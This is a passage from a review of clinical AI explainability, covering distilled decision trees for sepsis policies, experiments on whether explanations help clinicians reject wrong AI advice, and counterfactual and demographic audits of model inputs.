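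Other comparisons are more favourable to readable models. Zhu and colleagues' short additive scores predicted mortality in intensive care about as well as black-box models, and Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers readability by design the most promising response to opacity, ahead of post-hoc explanation and reliance on proven accuracy. However, these comparisons all used structured records, and an additive score cannot replace an assistant that reads clinical notes and answers typed questions.

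London also assumes that greater accuracy means better care. Researchers scored the antibiotic models on how well they predicted doctors' choices, which may have been wrong, and the pneumonia network was more accurate because it fitted records that reflected existing treatment. For a treatment recommender, a small loss of accuracy on past records may do patients no harm or a great deal of harm, and only a prospective trial could show which.

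### Decision trees that copy a sepsis policy

Researchers try to avoid the trade-off through distillation, in which they train an opaque model and then train a simple one to imitate it. Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, did this for sepsis treatment with records from MIMIC-III, the database used to develop the AI Clinician. They trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each possible treatment, and distilled the resulting policies into shallow decision trees. Steering the policy towards doctors' own choices during training raised its agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906, reportedly without lowering its estimated value. The trees reproduced the networks' policies with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

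Fidelity usually means the share of cases in which the copy chooses the same action as the original, as in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). By that definition, the sepsis trees would differ from the networks in at most one decision in 500. A hospital could then replace the network with the tree, which would remove Rudin's objection to separate explanations because the path through the tree would be the actual reason for the advice.

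If the hospital keeps the network and uses the tree only to explain it, high fidelity on past records doesn't show that the two use the same inputs. Fidelity measures how often their answers match, and models can match while using different inputs if those inputs are correlated. In the earlier example, lactate was the model's only input, but creatinine was high in exactly the same patients. A tree that used only creatinine would copy that model with a fidelity of 1.0 and name the wrong input for every patient. The mistake would matter for a later patient with high lactate and healthy kidneys, because the tree's answer would differ from the model's.

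An average also doesn't show where the disagreements occur. If the error rate is one in 500, the errors could all involve patients with both septic shock and heart failure, though they would be harmless if spread evenly over routine decisions. A high score is also easier to achieve when the policy usually gives the same advice.

Trees can also become too large to read. In the communication study, which was not about medicine, a tree with up to 15 questions on each path had about 1,800 internal nodes, each holding one question. Nobody could review the whole tree, but a user could follow the path for a single case, which is what a clinician needs at the bedside. Smaller trees may perform worse. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled policies for ten simulated control tasks into trees with a size limit of 1,024. On several tasks the trees did about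 as well as the original networks, but the average reward fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on a running robot and from 3,917 to 1,815 on a walking robot. It is unclear whether treating sepsis is more like the tasks where the trees did well or the ones where they did poorly.

Two other projects use methods other than trees. Pettit, Petersen and colleagues, in *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, look for short formulas that could replace neural networks trained on simulated sepsis. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, leaves the policy opaque but maps the patient states it can lead to, so that software can check mathematically whether the policy has stated properties. The results are only as accurate as the model of how patients move between states.

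A readable copy also inherits any faults in the original's training data. If a sepsis policy learned from blood pressures measured after treatment had started, a tree with a fidelity of 0.998 will repeat the resulting errors almost every time. The tree might make a fault easier to notice, for example if it recommended starting a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure was above 70 mmHg. But a question such as "Is mean arterial pressure below 65?" would look normal whichever four-hour window the training pressures came from.

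A tree can, however, give the clinician some information about the training population. Whoever builds it can count how many training examples reached the end of each path and print the number next to the recommendation. A clinician who saw that only 13 examples had followed the same path as the invented patient would know to be careful. The count would cover only patients with the same answers to the tree's questions, so if none of those questions is about heart failure, the count wouldn't show how many of the 13 had it.

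## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong recommendation?

Researchers have to watch clinicians use explanations to find out whether the explanations help them catch bad advice. Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model isn't enough, because a misleading chart might still prompt a doctor to look at the patient again, and a faithful one doesn't help if nobody reads it.

These studies report four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Confidence is how sure clinicians feel about the system or their own decision. Agreement is how often they do what the system recommends, and accuracy is how often their final decision is right. Selective rejection is how well they reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice, which is the skill they need to check a recommendation.

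Confidence, agreement and accuracy can all rise while clinicians get worse at catching errors. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. For simplicity, assume that clinicians always find the right answer when they reject wrong advice and always choose wrongly when they reject right advice.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
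| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement | 74% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 50% | 20% |

This explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, although clinicians would accept six more wrong recommendations. They would be showing more automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when the available evidence contradicts it. Aviation researchers were the first to describe this bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

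### Thinking aloud with the AI Clinician

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians talked through treatment decisions for four patients whose details came from real records. They had no AI for one patient and a recommendation from the AI Clinician for each of the other three. One recommendation came as plain text, one with a chart of the five most influential inputs, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers chose cases in which the system disagreed with what doctors had commonly done.

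The explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the system but hardly changed how often they agreed with it. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the system's usefulness 0.83 points higher with the chart of inputs than with plain text, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. They chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor as the system about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. Nobody knew which treatments were right, so the study could not measure clinicians' accuracy or whether they rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

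In the recordings, "agreement" covered several kinds of behaviour. Seven clinicians ignored the system throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The other 12 negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor. They could also negotiate over timing. One clinician didn't necessarily disagree with a recommended vasopressor, but would have given fluid first and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond.

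One clinician rejected the model's recommendation after seeing an explanation chart, because they could not see why low blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, should favour fluid over a vasopressor. But the chart used SHAP to show which inputs had placed the patient in one of the model's 750 states, not why the model preferred a particular treatment for that state.

Eleven of the 24 said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to a leg raise, which shows whether the heart can make use of more fluid. For the invented patient with heart failure, either test would probably help more than a list of the model's inputs.

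### Doses, and where doctors looked

In a larger experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a ranking of the inputs behind it.

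The AI recommendation shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour from what doctors chose without advice, and by 85 mL per hour when the ranking was added. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with or without the ranking. Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice. The researchers suggest that the recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that the ranking was too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. These results measure only agreement with the AI, because there was again no correct dose to compare with.

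*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test whether physicians would reject unsafe AI recommendations while accepting safe ones. The 38 physicians worked in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and chose doses before and after an AI recommendation appeared. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe per physician, and asked whether the physician would stop each one if a machine were about to carry it out.

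Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) but also 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Physicians did much better than guessing, but they were under no time pressure and the unsafe advice consisted of extreme doses, so errors in practice may be harder to spot.

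The physicians saw four kinds of explanation with every recommendation, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without any. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from the 19 physicians for whom the eye-tracking equipment worked. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

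The physicians also did not look back more at the chart or the monitor after seeing unsafe advice. They had already chosen their own doses, and the simplest interpretation is that they recognised a bad recommendation by how far it was from those doses. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

### Improving on bad advice

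Clinicians who are unsure what to do have less to compare a recommendation with. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on such cases. One of the profiles they searched for was very close to the invented patient, with borderline blood pressure, a history of heart failure and a lot of recent fluid. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's advice rated every treatment option, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating. They randomly assigned each physician one of three formats of advice, and withheld the advice for one case.

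| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from giving no advice, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did far better than they would have by following the recommendation, even though they had no explanation of the inputs.

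The physicians showed automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the same treatments without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But with poor advice they often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as keeping the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring choices were optimal much more often than choices further away. An ordinary measure of agreement would have counted them as rejections, although the advice had apparently helped. Seven physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, and five of those had seen the single recommendation.

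A direct recommendation can also do harm. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), participants decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their unaided decisions showed no bias, but prescriptive advice from a biased algorithm led both clinicians and non-experts to choose the police more often in emergencies involving African Americans.

### When the explanation shows the flaw

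A randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023 compared wrong diagnostic advice with and without an explanation, which the sepsis experiments did not do. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes its design. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure. After two cases without AI, they saw three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of them also saw heat maps as an explanation, showing the areas of the X-ray each model had relied on.

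| Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians lost when shown the biased model's predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes zero, so the heat maps may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

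The result is discouraging because the explanations pointed to the problem. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over the bones has to work out that the model is using the patient's age, while also trying to make a diagnosis.

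Physicians in the sepsis simulation caught most of the unsafe advice, perhaps because the doses were extreme. The biased model's answer did not look wrong, because pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an elderly patient with respiratory failure.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Language models state their reasons in words, which should be easier to understand than a heat map. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published in NEJM AI in April 2026. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically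 significant errors for the other. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a score 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9%, and a gap of 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis. The control group also had AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from right advice. It doesn't measure the damage done by using AI, which is how the newsletter presents it. Both groups also read ChatGPT's prose, so the trial can't show whether a wrong diagnosis without that prose would have misled fewer physicians.

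*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested the effect of a language model's answer separately from the effect of its reasoning. Physicians made a diagnosis, tried again after seeing the model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its chain of thought. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The odds ratios were 45.9 before physicians saw the reasoning and 54.2 after, but both confidence intervals range from below 10 to more than 5,000, so the size of the effect is essentially unknown.

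The outcome is also ambiguous because "unchanged" covers both physicians who kept a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong answer, as an auditor should, and physicians who were wrong both times. The physicians tended to rate biased answers as neutral or negative, which suggests that many noticed a problem even if they could not find the right diagnosis.

Few other studies address this question. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that research on physicians who use language models has mostly examined whether the models' diagnoses are correct, and has neglected how the models' explanations affect physicians' decisions.

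### Where explanations have helped

The evidence that explanations help comes mostly from studies of medical images. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a chest X-ray experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which explanations made non-specialists more accurate but did not help specialists. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) also reports that chest X-ray readers benefited from explanations they could check against the image.

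Specialists have less to gain from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The same review found that counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different result, scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts. This is not yet evidence that explanations help people reject only the wrong recommendations, because a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still miss the error.

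The type of task probably explains some of the difference between X-rays and sepsis. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of a scan and decide whether anything is there. A doctor who learns that lactate drove a fluid recommendation can confirm the lactate value, but has no similar way to check that the fluid will help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify independently.

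Expertise offers some protection, at least for images. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. But neither the think-aloud study nor the 2023 dosing experiment found that experienced doctors were clearly less willing to follow sepsis advice, perhaps because even experts disagree about the right dose.

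The effect of time pressure is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases rather than live consultations. There is reason to expect explanations to help less when clinicians are hurried, because they can add work. In the think-aloud study, clinicians rated cases about one point out of seven more difficult when they had a chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. A doctor with several unstable patients may skip such an explanation.

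### One patient at a time

A single heat map could reveal the fault in the biased pneumonia model, because bone density is not evidence of a lung infection. With other faults, every individual explanation looks normal. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, gives the example of doctors underdiagnosing heart failure in women. A model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk. For any one woman, a faithful explanation would show that her sex had lowered her estimated risk. Her doctor could not tell from this whether women had heart failure less often or earlier doctors had missed it, because finding out would require other patients' records.

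Using the system for a year might not help much either. Suppose it gives wrong advice to 10% of patients in general, but to 20% of those with both septic shock and heart failure, and that a doctor treats ten such patients a year. The doctor would have a 38% chance of seeing no more than one error among them. If the error rate for these patients were only 10%, the doctor would still have a 26% chance of seeing two or more. So the doctor could easily miss a real problem or suspect one that didn't exist.

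This calculation also assumes doctors can recognise an error when it happens. If a patient in septic shock dies after receiving the recommended dose, nobody can observe what a different dose would have done. If the patient survives, the advice may have been wrong but harmless.

Sivaraman and colleagues needed data from 6,928 patients to find a fault of this kind in their own system. Its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original doctors' decisions overall, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. This was a retrospective estimate, with the same weaknesses as the one for the AI Clinician. Still, it alerted the researchers to a possible fault that they could not have seen in any single recommendation, however accurate its explanation. The finding also matters for where hospitals might use such a system, because clinicians in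 an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), particularly wanted AI support for complex cases.

Explanations can reveal systematic faults to someone who examines the whole model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-III records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death, so the predictions could go wrong if visiting patterns changed. A doctor who saw "priest's visit" on one patient's chart might well have taken it as support for the prediction, since dying patients are often visited by priests.

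*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends collecting explanations for many cases and comparing the main inputs behind correct predictions with those behind incorrect ones. It warns that the same inputs may lead to correct predictions for some patients and incorrect ones for others. But the comparison requires knowing which predictions were wrong, and a clinician deciding on a treatment doesn't know that yet.

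## How can someone test which inputs drive a clinical model's output?

The most direct way to test whether an input affects a model's output is to change that input and run the model again. Anyone who can type a case into an assistant can do this without any explanation from the model. Other tests require a collection of patient records, the ability to retrain the model, or access to its parameters.

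### Changing one fact

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heart failure affects an assistant's advice on fluid for the invented patient in septic shock. It can test this with a counterfactual edit, writing two versions of the note that differ only in whether they mention heart failure. The assistant's answers vary from run to run, so the hospital submits each version 100 times. The assistant advises more fluid in 41 answers when the note mentions heart failure and in 62 when it doesn't.

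The difference is 21 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.069

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 35 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although the true effect could be small or large. If a clinician tried each version only ten times and got similar proportions, the interval would extend 43 points on either side of the estimate, and the test would show almost nothing.

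This result comes from one case. The same diagnosis might have no effect on the advice for a younger patient, or for one who has received less fluid. To make a general claim, the hospital would have to repeat the test on many notes, perhaps 200 from its own patients with septic shock. With 20 runs for each of the two versions of a note, that would take 8,000 queries. The hospital should also report how much the effect varies between cases, because an average effect of zero could mean either that heart failure never affects the advice or that it raises the chance of fluid advice for half the patients and lowers it for the rest.

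The tester also has to decide what "without heart failure" means. The edited note could state that the patient has no history of heart failure, or it could omit the subject. These edits can give different results because an assistant might treat a missing diagnosis as a healthy heart or as a gap in the record. Matton and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of edit and had a second language model write them, which makes large audits practical.

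An edit can also create an impossible patient. If the note no longer mentions heart failure but still includes a scan showing a very weak heart, the assistant responds to a contradiction that no real chart should contain. Removing the scan and the heart drugs as well would make the patient believable, but the 21 points would then measure the effect of all the changes combined.

Even a well-designed edit to the input measures only the size of an effect, and a clinician has to judge whether the effect is justified. Recommending less fluid for a patient with heart failure is defensible, though the evidence for it is weak. A similar change in the recommendation after editing the patient's insurance would have no clinical justification.

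### Was it the fact or the wording?

Changing a fact also changes the words in the note, and language models can be sensitive to wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by testing DeepSeek-R1 on 919 MedQA cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%.

They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The amount of change matters because a small Llama model changed its answers more often as the paraphrases became more extensive, from 6% to 14% on one question. For the invented patient, the hospital could add a third version that keeps the heart failure diagnosis but rewords it. If 45 of 100 runs then advise more fluid, compared with 41 originally, the effect of the diagnosis looks real. If 60 do, wording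 alone could explain most of the difference between the first two versions.

Yang and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine an earlier study of medical advice, which had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected two Llama models. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, none of them involving gender. Repeating the original question was not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit changed the output more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed the output no more than a paraphrase did.

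The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But the re-analysis used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the clinical meaning, both of which make a real effect harder to detect. So if swapping an input changes no more answers than paraphrasing does, the model may still be using that input.

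### Varying a value across its range

Comparing only two values is often not enough to test a measurement such as blood pressure. A hospital could instead vary an invented patient's mean arterial pressure across several values and count how many of 100 runs produce a recommendation for a vasopressor.

| Mean arterial pressure | Runs advising a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| 50 mmHg | 99 |
| 58 mmHg | 98 |
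| 64 mmHg | 93 |
| 66 mmHg | 41 |
| 72 mmHg | 12 |

Testing the full range of blood pressures shows that the model's output changes sharply around the guideline target of 65 mmHg. An auditor who tested only 58 and 64 would miss this change and conclude that blood pressure hardly mattered. Testing the full range can also reveal advice that moves in the wrong direction, if clinicians have written down the expected direction beforehand. It requires one set of runs per value, and results at the extremes are the least reliable because few patients have a pressure of 50 mmHg and otherwise normal results.

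An auditor can also ask the model what would have to be different about a case for its advice to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models this way. The researchers give the model an alternative answer to an exam question, such as a different dose of heparin, and ask it to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. The model then answers the rewritten question. The researchers count the edit as valid only if the model switches to the alternative answer and the edit is plausible, limited and not circular. A clinician could likewise ask an assistant what would make it advise more fluid, but would have to make that change and run the case again to see whether the reply was true.

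### Changing who the patient is

The largest query-based audits change a patient's demographic details and keep the clinical facts the same. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from the records of a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five language models rated the urgency of each case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The study used four versions of the prompt and collected 374,275 ratings.

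The researchers decided in advance to attribute differences within pairs to chance if they fell below 5%. All five models exceeded this threshold, so the researchers concluded that all were systematically sensitive to gender. However, one of their prompts removed the name, age and gender from both cases. The two cases in a pair should then be almost identical, so any remaining differences give a rough estimate of chance variation.

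| Model | Pairs with different ratings, gender and name swapped | Pairs with different ratings, name, age and gender removed | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent (gender and name swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

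Only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano gave different ratings much more often when the gender differed. For the other three models, chance could explain all of the differences, although removing the age may also have made the models less certain. The researchers repeated identical cases only for Gemini, which changed two of 499 ratings, so the 5% threshold was probably too low for some of the other models.

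The direction of the differences is more informative than their frequency, because it shows a sex bias that a count of changed ratings would miss. By chance alone, the man and the woman should be rated as less urgent equally often, but DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. The ratio was 2.15 (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44), and it fell to 1.00 when the demographic details were removed. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man ten times.

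Young and Matthews cite an earlier audit of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, which found a much smaller effect. In that audit, a language model rated the same case as less severe about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Neither result shows how many patients would be harmed. The Boston study used short structured summaries that left out the patient's appearance and ability to walk, and it did not establish which of two conflicting ratings was right.

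According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for other patients, and advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences. Sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference, especially since the pattern appeared in all nine models.

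A single model's biases can also differ in direction across tasks and patient groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested higher transfer rates for uninsured patients but lower pain medication needs for women. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one task or patient group covers the others.

Some personal details can legitimately affect care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to each case, for example that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. Needing an interpreter may be a reason for caution, because the history could be incomplete, but insurance status does not change how ill a patient is. The study compares each case containing the added phrase with the same case without it, so part of any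 difference in output could come from adding any text, regardless of what it says. Comparing "uninsured" with "insured" would avoid this problem.

### Shuffling an input or training without it

An auditor who has a working copy of the model and a set of patient records can calculate an input's permutation importance by shuffling that input's values among the patients and measuring how much the model's performance drops. If shuffling the lactate values lowers the area under the curve from 0.80 to 0.74, lactate has an importance of 0.06. The test takes little computation for a conventional risk score, since each shuffle requires only one more run of the model per patient.

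The result of shuffling an input depends on how common the finding is. In the AI Clinician's sepsis data, where 30.5% of admissions had heart failure, shuffling the heart failure column would change the entry for about 42% of patients. In the SAPS 3 sample, shuffling AIDS would change the entry for only about 1%, so AIDS would look unimportant.

As with single deletions from a note, shuffling only one of two correlated inputs, such as lactate and creatinine, can make that input look less important than it is. Shuffling them together gives a better estimate of their joint importance but doesn't separate their effects. Like the interventional version of SHAP, shuffling also produces records with combinations of values that no real patient could have.

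Permutation importance also requires known correct answers, which seriously limits its use for treatment recommenders, because nobody knows which dose would have been best. A hospital can instead shuffle an input's values across patients and count how many recommendations change. This shows whether the input influences the advice, but not whether that influence is good.

A developer can also remove an input and retrain the model. This tests something different, whether a new model can do without the input. *Machine Learning for Pre-Culture ESBL Risk Stratification* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an infection will resist many common antibiotics. The study used 132,955 cultures from 12 hospitals. SHAP ranked neighbourhood deprivation among the dominant predictors, yet removing the deprivation inputs lowered the area under the curve by only 0.027.

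The ranking and the small loss are compatible, because a model may rely heavily on deprivation when it is available and on other inputs when it isn't. The developers say the small loss makes fair use at the bedside possible, but other inputs that vary with deprivation could give the new model some of the same information. To check, they would have to test whether its predictions still differed between patients from richer and poorer neighbourhoods who had similar clinical findings.

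Retraining is affordable for a model with 45 inputs, like this one. Retraining a large language model would require finding and removing every relevant passage from the training text, then repeating an extremely expensive training process.

### Looking for shortcuts, including in images

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the records for reasons that have little to do with the disease. An auditor can test for one by looking for patients who have either the pattern or the disease, but not both. For the X-ray model that used old age as a sign of pneumonia, these would be older people with healthy lungs and younger people with pneumonia. A similar test of the Epic Sepsis Model excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. An auditor needs only records and outcomes to run such tests, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

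Testing which inputs matter is harder with images because age or disease severity is not a separate field that an auditor can edit. One solution is to train a second model to generate counterfactual images by altering an X-ray as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. Physicians then compare many pairs of original and altered images and describe the differences. If the bones became less dense whenever the predicted probability of pneumonia rose, that would be evidence that the classifier was using age, even if nobody had suspected it.

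This method shows that the altered image changes the output, but the generator may have changed several things at once. A physician might notice a change in the bones while the classifier was responding to a slight change in contrast. To tell which change mattered, the auditor would need to alter the bone density alone and run the classifier again. The generator may also be unable to produce some changes, and physicians can only describe the ones they can see. The audit takes a machine-learning team and many hours of specialist time, so a developer is more likely to be able to do it than a hospital.

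### Auditing a sepsis policy

An auditor can test a sepsis policy by varying the patient's condition over several time steps and checking whether the doses change as clinical guidelines would suggest. Ren and Liao (2026) call this a counterfactual clinical audit in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They tested two neural-network policies that they had trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to copy doctors' doses and received the patient's earlier treatments as inputs. HCT-RL did not receive those treatments and learned partly from estimated outcomes.

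MedDT looked better by the usual measures. Its mean squared error in reproducing the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4). The researchers then replaced the lactate values throughout each patient's record with each of 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, changing nothing else. As lactate rose, the treatment recommended by HCT-RL increased steadily, by about 10% in total. The treatment recommended by MedDT fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly recovered at the highest levels.

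A second test lowered the blood pressure, either alone or together with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor more steeply when all three got worse. MedDT responded about the same in both cases, and on a newer set of records from the same hospital it gave less vasopressor to the sicker patients. This test produces more believable patients than the lactate test because it changes several inputs together.

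Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to what they call toxic mimicry. Doctors sometimes reduce treatment for dying patients because the goal is now comfort, and a model that copies them could learn to reduce treatment whenever lactate is very high. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing such patients and retraining the model. They also followed the data preparation of the AI Clinician's developers, who had excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) also describes the standard sepsis data as excluding palliative patients. Some of these patients may have remained in the data, but the exclusion makes the explanation less certain.

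The lactate test has other weaknesses. It combines fluid and vasopressor into one measure of treatment, so it can't establish the abstract's claim that MedDT reduced the vasopressor. It also used only one training run of each model. Because MedDT still received the original treatments, its input could describe a patient with extreme lactate whose doctors had apparently done very little.

A third test added random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, on the assumption that a sound policy's doses should barely change. MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's. But some change could be justified, since a doctor might well consider the patient's kidneys before giving more fluid.

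Despite these reservations, the audit found behaviour that the two standard scores had missed. A hospital with a test copy of the model and suitable records could repeat the audit without seeing the model's parameters. The researchers describe it as a necessary safety screen and say that a policy that passes would still need a prospective trial.

An audit of a policy's responses also can't show whether the treatment records were a sound basis for learning those responses. Spear and colleagues examined this by reweighting sepsis patients according to how likely they were to receive the treatment they got. After reweighting, groups who received different treatments should look alike if the recorded inputs capture the reasons for treatment and the estimated probabilities are right. The groups did not look alike by the usual standard. After the first two or three four-hour steps, the weights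 made them less alike on average, and the estimates became too variable to interpret.

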